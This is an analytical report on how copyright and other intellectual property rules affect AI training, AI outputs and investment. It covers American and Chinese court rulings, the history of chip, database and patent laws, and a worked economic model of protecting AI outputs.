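The first appeals court ruling came on 29 September 2026, and the AI company lost. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use.

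*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the judges' reasoning. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and that its users never saw them. The judges answered that Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the purpose was nearly the same. Ross could have written its training questions from the court opinions, which are free to copy, but it used the headnotes because they were easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The court ruled against Ross despite its warning that doing so would stall AI development.

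The decision may not apply to chatbots, because the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. Brinsa's account does not support so broad a reading, because the finding of market harm rested on Ross building a direct substitute for Westlaw. Even so, Madigan thinks the reasoning should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Copyright Alliance, 2026).

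The US government has sided with the developers. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the New York litigation against OpenAI, which includes the New York Times's lawsuit. The department argued that training language models on written works is highly transformative and that requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also said that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, so licensing would reduce competition among developers.

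The Department of Justice rejected the theory of market dilution, which would hold developers responsible for the harm done when a model's outputs compete with the kind of works it learned from. According to the blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department argued that courts should judge outputs separately from training, and that a new work in the same genre does not count as harm unless it is substantially similar to the original. The law professor Matthew Sag, who largely agrees with the filing, notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that separating training from possibly infringing outputs is central to the department's reasoning.

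The filing does not bind the judge or represent a settled view across the government. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised the Copyright Office and the patent office. The Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some is not, according to EconoTimes in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

In January 2025, the Copyright Office rejected an argument about foreign competition that commenters had raised in the debate over ownership of outputs. The Justice Department later used the same argument about training. By the economists' definition, the American government is therefore already using copyright as industrial policy, but for training rather than ownership of outputs.

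### Training under Chinese law

On paper, Chinese law is less generous to developers than American law. The Chinese lawyers Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026) explain in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (roughly, "A Chinese-law compliance checklist for companies that train AI models") that Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the situations in which people may use a work without permission, and training is not among them. American fair use is open-ended, so judges can apply it to unforeseen uses.

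In 2011 the Supreme People's Court told judges that, in special cases where technical innovation and commercial development made it necessary, they could weigh factors much like the four in American fair use law. Lawyers disagree about whether this lets a court excuse a use that China's copyright statute does not mention.

Chinese courts have so far mostly avoided ruling on training. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that offered image generation through another company's model. When a user asked for Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, the site produced pictures very close to the original. The court ordered the site to block such results and pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), but did not rule on training.

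In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform partly responsible after users uploaded Ultraman pictures, trained LoRA models on them and published the results. LoRA models are small add-ons that teach a larger model to draw a particular character or style. The court ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan, but added that training could count as fair use if it did not aim to reproduce a work's original expression, did not interfere with the work's normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. The appeals court upheld the result that December without ruling on this point.

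In April 2026, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court took a different approach, holding that training infringes the right to copy only when the model goes on to produce something substantially similar to the original. A user had trained two add-ons on more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and sold the add-ons. He was liable because they produced substantially similar output. The platform was not liable because it had reviewed models before publication and removed the infringing ones when notified.

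These rulings favour AI companies, but in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases the users had supplied the training pictures. Cai and Qiu caution that the courts have not yet decided what happens when a developer trains a model on works it gathered itself.

In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court left open whether AI training infringes copyright, along with the question of copyright in AI outputs. An Ranran reports that the drafters had heard from two camps. One wanted to treat training as fair use or as no infringement, arguing that it resembles human learning and does not usually reproduce the works or interfere with their normal use. This camp also argued that getting permission from many scattered owners would cost too much and hold back AI.

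The other camp replied that models sometimes reproduce works or generate material that competes with them. It thought that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that existing law does not allow an exception. The first camp's point about cost is the same one Hwang and Levine make about licensing, so the debate is much the same in both countries.

Until there is a rule, the court plans to guide judges through reference cases and by answering their questions on an internal legal service, according to its newspaper, the People's Court Daily (2026). The court was more willing to help developers on the use of personal information. Training on information that people have lawfully made public generally does not infringe their rights if the use is reasonable and they have not refused, though uses that seriously affect someone still need consent.

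The court's rule that developers may have to produce records of their training data also makes it easier to sue them for copyright infringement. The copyright owner must first show that the system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then respond with evidence that outsiders cannot get.

China's copyright regulator wants a fair-use system for training, which would remove much of this risk. If China adopted it and American courts ruled against developers, the two countries would differ much more on training than they now do on ownership of AI pictures.

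### What each lever is worth

The table gives one public figure for each of the main levers. The figures measure different things, so they show only rough scale.

| Lever | A figure for its size |
|---|---|
| Ownership of outputs | 500 and 10,000 yuan, the awards in the two best-known Chinese cases |
| Lawsuits over training | $1.5 billion, Anthropic's settlement with authors |
| Licences for training data | More than $250 million over five years, the reported value of OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp |
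| Data centres | About $80 billion, Microsoft's plan for AI data centres in its 2025 financial year |
| Export controls on chips | About $8 billion, the sales Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter of 2025 |

The awards understate what ownership is worth, because most of its value would come from higher prices rather than lawsuits. But the awards are far smaller than the other sums.

Anthropic's settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each, or about $1.5 billion in total. The legal maximum for deliberate copying was $75 billion, which explains Hwang and Levine's alarm. The settlement was 2 percent of that maximum and less than 2 percent of Microsoft's plan for a single year. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Jernite and colleagues. The largest settlement so far therefore did not threaten the company's survival, although a smaller developer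 might not have survived it.

Computing power probably matters more than either copyright question. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Nvidia expected to lose money from one such change, which required licences for a chip it had designed for Chinese customers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that China had about 15 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group tracked.

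Chip controls also keep a resource from the other country, which ownership rules cannot do. However, the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

### Film, games and the disputed need for free training

The argument that ownership of outputs matters little applies to companies that build models. A game studio, by contrast, earns money from its characters for years through sequels, toys and clothing. If a model drew a character from prompts alone, American law would let anyone put that character on a T-shirt. Film studios and design agencies have similar worries, as do software companies, which can also rely on secrecy and contracts.

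A studio can usually solve the problem by having an artist draw the character first or rework the result, which costs little compared with making a game. The rule matters more to a small company that uses AI because it cannot afford artists. Ownership therefore matters little to a government that wants the best models, but it could matter more to one that wants a large film or games industry.

Rights-holders reject the claim that competing with China requires letting developers train on their work for free. Fischer and Flynn report that publishers have criticised the Justice Department on this point. Vivek Shah, who runs the publisher Ziff Davis, called its argument muddled. The department describes licensing as cumbersome but takes no position on whether a licensing system is feasible. Publishers can point to deals like News Corp's, which show that developers can pay for some material. Those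 deals don't show that a developer could license everything in a training set, which Hwang and Levine doubt.

Dai and colleagues think that both free training and strong individual rights would fail. Like Angela Huyue Zhang, they worry that free training will lead people to create less, and they point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, which lost much of its traffic after ChatGPT appeared. In their mathematical model, strong rights do not solve the problem either, because a few large AI companies can push down the price they pay each creator. The most original creators lose most, since developers prefer typical material.

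One proposal is an organisation that would bargain with AI companies on behalf of many creators and divide the money according to how much each creator's work contributes. The model behind the proposal assumes that the organisation knows these contributions, but Hwang and Levine say nobody can measure them.

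## What earlier intellectual property programmes did to investment

Since 1980, governments have tried several times to strengthen an industry by expanding intellectual property rights, often with a foreign rival in mind. If such rights attract investment, they should have done so in computer chips, software, databases or patented inventions. The U.S. Copyright Office set aside the American chip law as a precedent because companies had used it so little, but the industry had asked for that law, so its low use is some evidence of what such laws achieve.

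### Chips and the rivalry with Japan

American chipmakers began asking Congress for more protection in the late 1970s. Manufacturers build a chip in layers, shaping each one by shining light through a patterned stencil called a mask. A competitor could buy the finished chip, photograph its layers and make its own masks from the photographs. According to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984), developing a new chip could cost up to $100 million, while copying one took several months and less than $50,000. The copier could then undersell the company that had paid for the design. The committee warned that American leadership in the industry "may vanish" unless the law changed.

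Most chip layouts were not inventive enough for a patent, and American copyright does not protect the functional design of a useful object. Congress therefore created a separate ten-year right in chip layouts. Competitors may still copy a layout to study it and use what they learn in an original layout of their own.

Japan was the rival that most worried the industry, and foreign competition was one reason Congress did not simply extend copyright to chip layouts. Under the main copyright treaty the United States then belonged to, protecting American layouts would have meant protecting Japanese ones too. The House Judiciary Committee feared that Americans would "receive no protection in return". A separate right let Congress insist on reciprocity, under which foreigners get protection if their own country protects Americans. However, under the statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection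 of Semiconductor Chip Products* reproduces, a foreign company also qualifies if it first sells the chip in the United States.

Reciprocity worked very well as diplomacy. At the U.S. Senate hearing *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), a senator who had helped develop the law said its drafters had meant it to become the worldwide standard. Japan passed its own chip law in 1985, and the European Community told its members to do the same a year later. Goldberg (1993), in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study*, counted 19 countries whose companies had received interim American protection, including Japan, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom. Goldberg, a copyright lawyer, called the method "arm-twisting" and thought that resentment of it might have made a treaty harder to reach. Countries negotiated a treaty in 1989, but no major chip-producing country supported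 it. In the 1990s, world trade rules required chip protection everywhere.

This success also removed any advantage the United States had from legislating first. Once Japan had its law, Japanese companies had the same right in the United States as American ones. In 1986, two years after Congress acted, Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales, and the Americans did not regain the lead until 1993. They had lost the market for memory chips mainly on price and manufacturing quality, which legal protection for chip layouts could not improve. The chip law probably contributed little to their recovery, which followed a trade agreement with Japan, federal money for a research consortium called Sematech, and Intel's success with microprocessors.

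Companies also hardly ever sued under the law. By 1992 American courts had published a decision in only one dispute, between the chipmakers Brooktree and Advanced Micro Devices. JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened* is named for the flood of litigation that lawyers had expected. Goldberg reported that people in the industry attributed the lack of lawsuits to the exception that let companies study a rival's chip. Specialist firms would take a chip apart for $10,000 to $30,000 and supply the paperwork a competitor needed to defend itself in court. Direct copying also became much less attractive as circuits shrank, because a copier had to spend heavily on analysis before a stolen layout would work.

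The lack of lawsuits might also mean that the law deterred copiers. There is also no good comparison country, because most of the industrialised world passed similar laws within a few years. The chip case is therefore weak evidence on whether the right encouraged any investment. It is better evidence against the larger promise that the law would protect American leadership in chips, because that leadership disappeared for seven years anyway.

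### Software and Japan's weaker right

Congress confirmed in 1980 that copyright covers computer programs. Goldberg describes the amendment as little more than a restatement of what lawmakers had already accepted in 1976. It gave American software companies a right that then lasted 75 years for a program they had published.

In 1983 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which led the country's industrial policy, proposed protecting programs under a separate law instead of copyright. Protection would last about 15 years, and the government could order an owner to license a program to other companies. Fujitsu and Hitachi built computers that could run IBM's software, so Japanese manufacturers stood to gain from weaker protection. American officials and companies objected strongly. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which was responsible for copyright, also wanted to keep programs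 under copyright. The ministry gave way, and in 1985 Japan amended its copyright law to cover programs. The TRIPS agreement later required nearly every trading nation to protect software by copyright.

The dispute between the United States and Japan over software copyright is the clearest earlier example of two governments arguing about whether strong or weak ownership would help their industries. It is poor evidence about who was right, because Japan never tried the weaker law. American companies went on to dominate packaged software, in Japan as well as at home, while Japanese companies led the world in video games for many years. Copyright law was broadly the same in both countries, so it cannot explain why they led in different fields. American companies had started earlier and had a much larger home market for business programs.

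Goldberg preferred the software approach, which used copyright, to the chip approach, which created a new kind of right. Programs fitted into existing treaties, while the new right needed a new treaty that nobody could agree on. Judges also adapted copyright to new kinds of program without much help from Congress. The chip law covered only circuits on semiconductor material, and Goldberg listed products made in much the same way that it might not protect, including flat-panel displays, recording heads and some new transistors. As a copyright lawyer he had reason to favour copyright, but his examples are hard to dispute.

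### Europe's database right

The European Union created a right in databases in 1996, and the United States never did. Comparing the results in the two places is the closest thing this field has to a natural experiment.

The European Union's database right protects anyone who makes a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if the work involves no creativity. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts another 15. The European Commission hoped it would attract investment in European databases and close the gap with the United States, where a plain collection of facts has no copyright. Several American bills proposed a similar right, but Congress passed none of them, partly because lawmakers feared creating indirect ownership of information and partly because they thought existing law was enough.

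Databases do not have to be registered, so nobody knows how many exist. Researchers instead counted entries in the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial reference work. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001) summarises the best-known early study, by Stephen Maurer. He followed 1,164 database providers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and France from 1993 to 2001, and interviewed officials, lawyers, academics and executives. He found a one-time boost in database production and the number of new companies, after which growth returned to its earlier rate.

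*Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* (2008) reports that the number of companies entering the market jumped in Britain, France and Germany after they adopted the right in 1998, but not in the United States. This is the best evidence that the right had an effect, but it has two weaknesses. The data cover companies entering the market, not those that stayed, so they may understate the effect of a single wave of entrants if most of them survived. British law also already protected databases that had taken mainly effort to compile, so the new right changed less in Britain than in France or Germany. Britain had a jump too, which suggests that some of the increase had another cause.

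The European Commission published its own evaluation in 2005. Western Europe had 3,092 entries in the directory in 1998 and 3,095 in 2004, and the Commission concluded that the right's economic effect was "unproven". Its *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) repeated the exercise with figures up to 2013. The table combines the two evaluations. The categories changed slightly over the years, with some figures covering North America and others only the United States.

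| Year | Europe | United States or North America | American databases for each European one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 22% of the world total | 69% | 3.1 |
| 2001 | 34% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 2004 | 24% | 72% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 4,684 databases | 14,604 databases | 3.1 |

Europe closed part of the gap while its members were adopting the right, then lost the whole gain within about three years. The 2005 evaluation reported that the ratio worsened from nearly one to two in 1996 to one to three in 2004, but its own percentages give about one to three in both years. The right therefore seems to have produced no lasting gain for Europe.

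Other details also make it hard to credit the early gain to the right. The number of European entries fell from 2001, just when most member states had put the right into law. It rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, just after the EU's highest court had narrowed the right. The European Commission attributed this rise to publishers moving their databases online.

In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled, in cases about horse-racing data and football fixture lists, that the EU database right rewards companies for gathering existing information, not for creating it. A football league needs fixtures to play football and would draw them up without any right in the list. The Commission thought the rulings were sensible because the right was meant to encourage people to build databases. In 2023 the EU's Data Act also excluded data generated by connected devices from the right. European lawmakers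 have thus moved away from protecting what machines produce routinely.

Database owners value the right more than one would expect from the directory figures. The Commission surveyed 500 producers in 2005, and 101 replied. Of those who replied, 75 percent had heard of the right, and 80 percent of that group felt protected or well protected by it. In a 2017 public consultation, about half the owners agreed that the right encouraged investment or production. But in a separate survey for the 2018 evaluation, most owners said it had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents. Experts told the Commission that companies rarely mention the right in licences and turn to it mainly after someone has copied from their databases.

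These answers can all be true. An owner may value the right because it helps her stop copiers, and she would lose something if lawmakers repealed it, but she might have built the same database without it. If most owners are in this position, the right transfers money to them without producing many more databases.

The evidence is limited because the directory counts a small list and an enormous archive as one entry each and does not measure money spent. It also missed much of the change from separate CD-ROMs to websites that gave access to many databases at once. The European Commission asked industry for better statistics but received none. Many users may not have noticed the right. According to the *Response to the European Commission on the evaluation of EU rules* (2006) from EBLIDA, which represents library associations, Europe coped with the law's wide scope by "almost totally ignoring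 it".

Europe's version of reciprocity also had little visible effect. American companies can get the database right if they open an office in the EU with a genuine link to the local economy, or if Congress passes a comparable law. *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* reports that there was no "massive move" of foreign companies to Europe. Its source is a lawyer's remark at a 2001 symposium, which is thin evidence, but nobody seems to have found such a move since. The United States did not copy the law either, so for years Europe offered a protection that the United States did not, and it still gained no lasting advantage.

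Critics had predicted that the right would lock up information, but the Commission found no significant case of that, so the harm may have been as modest as the benefit. The law professor Mark Davison, quoted by Onsrud, called the law a "mistake" and argued that governments find it almost impossible to remove a right once people own it. The Commission listed repeal as an option in 2005, but the right is still in force.

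### Patent reforms and China's patent subsidies

Economists have studied patents more thoroughly than protection for chips or databases, because patent offices keep records. Josh Lerner's *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (2002) covers 177 significant changes in patent policy across 60 countries. Because a country's own reform could distort its domestic patent counts, Lerner also counted the patents its inventors applied for in Britain. Stronger protection brought in more applications from foreigners. But after he allowed for worldwide trends in patenting, applications from the country's own residents fell slightly, both at home and in Britain.

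Patent counts are a rough measure of innovation, and governments often change patent law alongside other economic policies. Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter avoided some of these problems in *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?* (2001) by studying one reform closely. From 1988 Japan let applicants put several related claims into a single patent, which made each patent broader. Sakakibara and Branstetter interviewed patent specialists, who thought the change was significant, and examined 307 Japanese companies. They found no increase in research spending or innovation that they could plausibly attribute to the reform. Most of the companies were established and already had strong reasons to innovate, so the result might have been different for new ones.

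The strongest evidence on the other side concerns foreign companies. In *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (2006), Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and Fritz Foley studied American multinationals in 16 countries, including China and Japan, that strengthened their intellectual property laws between 1982 and 1999. After the reforms, the companies' foreign subsidiaries paid more to their American parents for technology and spent more on research. Among companies that relied heavily on patents, the payments rose by more than 30 percent.

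So better protection can bring in foreign technology, which supports the investment argument. It worked because companies that manufacture in a new country have to send designs and know-how there, and local competitors can learn them. A seller of AI pictures doesn't take that risk, because she can serve the Chinese market from the United States.

China also tried the more direct approach of paying people to apply for patents. Shanghai began covering applicants' fees in 1999, and nearly every province had a similar scheme by 2007. Some local governments paid more than an application cost, so an applicant could profit from a worthless idea. The schemes supported a national drive to catch up with the United States, Japan and Europe. In 2011 China's patent office overtook the American one as the busiest in the world.

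Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated in *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* (2015) that China's patent subsidies had raised patent numbers by more than 30 percent. They also found that some schemes led applicants to accept narrower patents, which are easier to get and less useful. Zhen Lei, Zhen Sun and Brian Wright found in *Patent Subsidy and Patent Filing in China* (2012) that when the city of Zhangjiagang raised its subsidies in 2006, applicants responded partly by splitting one invention into several applications. But Dang and Motohashi found that Chinese companies' patents still tracked their research spending, so a large part of the growth reflected real research.

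The central government eventually decided that the payments were doing harm. In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications by the end of June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Grants of utility models, shorter-term patents that receive only a light examination, fell from about 3.1 million in 2021 to about 2.1 million in 2023, while applications for full invention patents kept growing. The office had also begun to examine applications more strictly, so the end of the subsidies explains only part of the fall.

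Patent subsidies differ from stronger patent rights because they reward people for applying even if the patent never earns anything. Officials then pay for the number of rights and not for what those rights protect. China's target for copyright registrations carries a similar risk, since AI makes it much cheaper to produce a work than an invention.

### Britain's protection for computer-generated works

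Britain is the only country whose government protected machine-made work partly to encourage investment in AI. Its 1988 copyright statute covers written, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates with no human author. Lord Young of Graffham, then trade secretary, told Parliament that the aim was to let people invest in AI systems "with confidence", according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The decision was not a response to any particular rival. Ministers also had weather maps, statistical data and the output of early expert systems in mind.

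Almost nobody seems to have used the protection. In the best-known case to apply it, decided in 2006, the judge ruled that the author of an arcade pool game's frames was the person who had designed and programmed the game, but the claim failed because the competing games had not copied enough. Lawyers also disagree about whether the rule makes sense. It covers only original works, and modern British law treats a work as original if it reflects its author's own creative choices, an odd test for a work with no human author.

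Between December 2024 and February 2025, the UK Government consulted the public on its rule protecting computer-generated works. The wider consultation received 11,520 responses, fewer than half of which dealt with such works. Of the online respondents who answered on this issue, 78 percent did not want to keep the protection. This was unsurprising, since most came from the creative industries. AI companies hardly defended the rule, which is more telling. OpenAI replied that removing the protection would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in what its models generate.

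Some respondents opposed removal. About a third of online respondents answered a question on how it would affect their own organisation, and 41 percent of those expected some harm. Many thought it would cause confusion and preferred reform. A few argued that it would discourage AI development, but the government found little solid evidence from either side on the economic effects.

In March 2026 the government reported minimal evidence that anyone was actively using the protection or that it affected innovation, and proposed to remove it without giving a date. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes removal as likely but deferred while officials continue to monitor the rule. If the protection is removed, British law would still protect AI-generated sound recordings and films, because it protects the investment of whoever produces them and does not require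 human creativity. Mainly text and pictures would lose protection.

The government also pointed out that the United States and China have no such rule and attract more investment in AI than Britain does. This is weak evidence of the rule's effect on investment, since both countries are much larger and have far more computing power. Britain's rule is close to the proposals for owning AI outputs, but it has had a fair test only since about 2022, when machines began producing pictures and text that many people wanted to buy. It also applies only to copying in Britain, where a seller earns a small part of her worldwide income. A similar rule in the United States or China would cover a much larger market.

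### What carries over to AI outputs

The economic argument for the chip law was that designing a chip could cost about 2,000 times as much as copying one. Ordinary AI pictures have no such gap between the cost of making and copying them, and the UK government used similar reasoning against its own rule. Outputs that are expensive to test, such as drug candidates, are more like chips, but patents already cover many of them.

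The chip and database laws suggest two ways other countries might respond if China created a new right in AI outputs and reserved it for its own companies. Foreign chipmakers badly wanted to sell in the United States, so their governments copied the American law, and American chipmakers lost their advantage. American database companies could manage without the European right, so Congress ignored it. American companies sell few AI pictures or texts in China, so the United States would be more likely to ignore a Chinese right than to copy it. Any subsidiaries that American companies opened in China to qualify would bring little investment if a small office was enough.

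Judges could also narrow a new right much as they narrowed the database right. A retailer would generate thousands of product descriptions whether or not it owned them, because it needs them to sell its products, just as a football league needs its fixture list. If lawmakers rewarded investment in AI outputs, a court would have to decide whether writing a few prompts counted as investment. Lawmakers would also have to define the technology, and Goldberg's complaint about chips would apply even more to AI, because the systems change so much from year to year.

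Governments would find a bad rule hard to undo. China could end its patent subsidies with an instruction to local officials, because nobody owned a right to future payments. The European database right has survived two unfavourable evaluations, and Britain has left its rule in place for now although few people use it. Some commenters on AI outputs have suggested a shorter term, which would limit how long each owner could keep others out. New owners could still acquire the right every year unless the law itself also expired.

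Chipmakers and database publishers owned the products they had invested in, so rights in those products benefited them directly. AI developers usually leave the rights in outputs to their customers, so they would gain only if those customers spent more on their models. Even if a study had found that ownership strongly affected chip design or databases, it would not have tested this part of the investment argument for AI outputs.

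AI could also make the early boost from a new right larger than it was for European databases. A company needed months and a staff to build a database in 1998, while sellers of AI pictures could respond within days. But they could respond as quickly in any other country that offered the same right, and a sudden increase in pictures would lower the price that was supposed to attract them.

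## What is known about AI outputs, prices and investment

There is little direct evidence on how ownership of AI outputs affects prices and investment. One study found that prices for AI art fell after an American court ruled that a machine-made picture could not be copyrighted. Another uses an economic model to examine how creators and developers might respond to stronger protection. Nobody seems to have measured whether an ownership rule has moved AI investment from one country to another, although supporters of protection promise governments that it will.

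### The freelancing price study

*AI art in the gig economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) examines how refusing copyright affects online labour markets. Yang and Zhang report its main result: prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 percent after the trial court ruled against Stephen Thaler in August 2023.

If the ruling caused the whole fall, clients had been paying a good deal for the prospect of owning the picture. That would support the first step of the investment argument, that buyers pay more for what competitors cannot copy. It would be much weaker evidence for the later steps, because freelancers' prices are only distantly connected to developers' budgets.

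Yang and Zhang state the result in one sentence and leave out the comparison group. The comparison matters because AI art was getting cheaper for other reasons. On China's leading platform for commissioned art, the average price of anime-style pictures fell by 64 percent after someone leaked an advanced image model. The leak lowered the cost of producing pictures without changing who could own them, yet prices fell twice as far as they did after the American ruling.

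Image generators also improved quickly around the time of the ruling. Stability AI released a much better version of Stable Diffusion in July 2023, and OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT that October. A client who can make a decent picture herself will pay a freelancer less for one, regardless of the law.

The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study in which listings for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17 percent relative to more manual jobs after image generators appeared. The study's data ended in July 2023, a month before the court ruled, so the decline began before the ruling.

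Clients have also become more sensitive to price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, used contracts from the freelancing site Upwork to measure how well a freelancer's profile and hourly rate each predicted demand for their work. After ChatGPT's release, profiles predicted demand less well and rates predicted it better in the work most exposed to AI. Greater price sensitivity would push prices down even if every output had full copyright.

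A comparison with hand-drawn art would not rule out these causes, because a better image generator lowers the cost of AI art much more than the cost of a drawing. AI pictures that a freelancer has substantially reworked by hand would make a better comparison, because they come from the same tools but the freelancer can own her changes.

The ruling was also an odd event to study because it changed little for most freelancers. The Copyright Office had already told all applicants in March 2023 to leave AI-generated material out of their claims, and the judge did not decide what freelancers can own when they write prompts and edit the results.

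Any effect on prices therefore probably came through the news. Cooley's *District Court Confirms ‘Human Authorship’ Requirement, Sets Copyright Boundary for AI-Generated Works* (2023) called the decision the first of its kind from a federal court. Fiverr (2023), a large platform that sells the work of human freelancers, announced its chief executive's support within five days, though it had a commercial reason to welcome the ruling. The announcement shows that the platform had noticed the ruling, but not that clients had. If clients thought the ruling was broader than it was, prices might have recovered once they understood it better.

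### Yang and Zhang's model, worked through

Yang and Zhang's model covers the middle of the investment argument, from what creators earn to how good the AI becomes. Each creator can make one work in each of two periods. A good work is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing. The creator's skill, *x*, lies between 0 and 1 and is the chance that a work she makes by hand will be good. By hand, she expects to earn

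βx − cH

where β is the share of a good work's value that copyright lets her collect and cH is what the work costs her to make. If she uses AI, she expects to earn

φβ[λX + (1−λ)x] − cA − p

Here X is the quality of the AI model, also between 0 and 1, λ is how much the result depends on the model rather than on her, cA is her cost when she uses AI, and p is the price of the tool. The strength of protection is φ, and at φ = 1 an AI output earns as much as an equally good human work. Yang and Zhang keep φ above zero because people can sell a picture without having copyright in it.

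Each creator picks the more profitable option, or makes nothing if both would lose money. As an illustration, suppose β = 0.8, cH = 0.3, cA = 0.1, λ = 0.5, X = 0.6 and p = 0. These numbers do not describe any real market.

With half protection (φ = 0.5), a creator with skill x earns 0.8x − 0.3 by hand and 0.2x + 0.02 with AI. These earnings are equal at a skill of about 0.53. A creator with a skill of 0.4 earns 0.02 by hand and 0.10 with AI, so she uses AI. One with a skill of 0.9 earns 0.42 by hand and 0.20 with AI, so she works by hand.

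With full protection (φ = 1), a creator of skill x earns 0.4x + 0.14 using AI. Even the most skilled creator now earns more with AI (0.54) than without it (0.50), so nobody works by hand. The table shows the results for 100 creators whose skills are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| For every 100 creators | Half protection | Full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 47 | 0 |
| Creators who use AI | 53 | 100 |
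| Good works made by hand | 36 | 0 |
| Good works made with AI | 23 | 55 |
| Creators' income after costs | 19 | 34 |
| Value left to buyers | 21 | 11 |

Full protection nearly doubles creators' income and halves what buyers gain. The number of good works falls slightly, from 59 to 55, because skilled people switch to a tool that is cheaper but succeeds less often for them. Creators and buyers together are still better off, at 45 compared with 40, because making works costs much less.

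If AI art had earned as much as human art before the ruling, and the ruling caused the whole 32 percent price fall, φ would have dropped from 1 to 0.68. In this example, 69 of the 100 creators would still use AI.

### What happens to the AI model

In the second period, the developer improves its model by training on human work. Yang and Zhang assume that each improvement takes more data than the last. The table below applies their formula to the same example. The model starts at a quality of 0.60, and there are twice as many creators in the second period, as in most of their own examples. When data is plentiful, the developer has an unlimited stock of older human work, and when it is scarce, the developer has only the good works people made by hand in the first period. A fee of 0.2 means the developer pays a fifth of a good work's value to train on it.

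| Training data and its price | Model quality with half protection | Model quality with full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful and free | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plentiful, with a fee of 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Scarce and free | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Scarce, with a fee of 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

When data are plentiful and the developer pays for them, stronger protection helps AI development because it makes a better model worth more to users. A rise of 0.1 in model quality is worth 0.02 to each user under half protection and 0.04 under full protection, so the developer buys more data under full protection.

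When training data are plentiful and free, protecting AI outputs does not affect the AI model's quality, because the developer trains on everything it can get and reaches the highest possible quality either way. In this part of the economic model, ownership of outputs raises creators' income but does not improve the technology. This weakens the case for combining free training with ownership of outputs to speed up AI.

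When training data are scarce and free, full protection of AI outputs stops the AI model from improving. Everyone switches to AI, so there is no new human work to train on and the model's quality stays at 0.60. Half protection leaves 36 good human works, which is enough to raise the quality to 0.93.

A training fee changes this result because it pays people to keep working by hand. Under full protection, 27 of the 100 creators go back to handwork when they can also sell it for training, and quality reaches 0.87. Under half protection, enough people work by hand anyway, so the fee mostly raises the price of data, and quality is lower than with free training. If the fee is very high, the developer stops buying data and creators earn nothing from training.

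Yang and Zhang conclude that governments should set the level of protection for AI outputs and the training fee together when data are scarce. They find that the best level of protection depends mainly on what a government wants. A government that cares only about buyers would choose the weakest protection, while one that wants better AI would choose much stronger protection if it could also set the training fee. The best fee changes more than the best level of protection as the market grows and training becomes more efficient, so the fee is the more useful rule to adjust.

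### What the model leaves out

Full protection reduces AI quality by less if developers can also train on good AI outputs. In the example with scarce, free data, if each AI output is a quarter as useful as a human work, quality is 0.95 under half protection and 0.80 under full protection. If AI outputs are as useful as human works, the gap almost disappears, with quality at 0.98 under half protection and 0.97 under full protection. Developers already train on AI outputs, known as synthetic data, so the danger is probably smaller than in the basic model.

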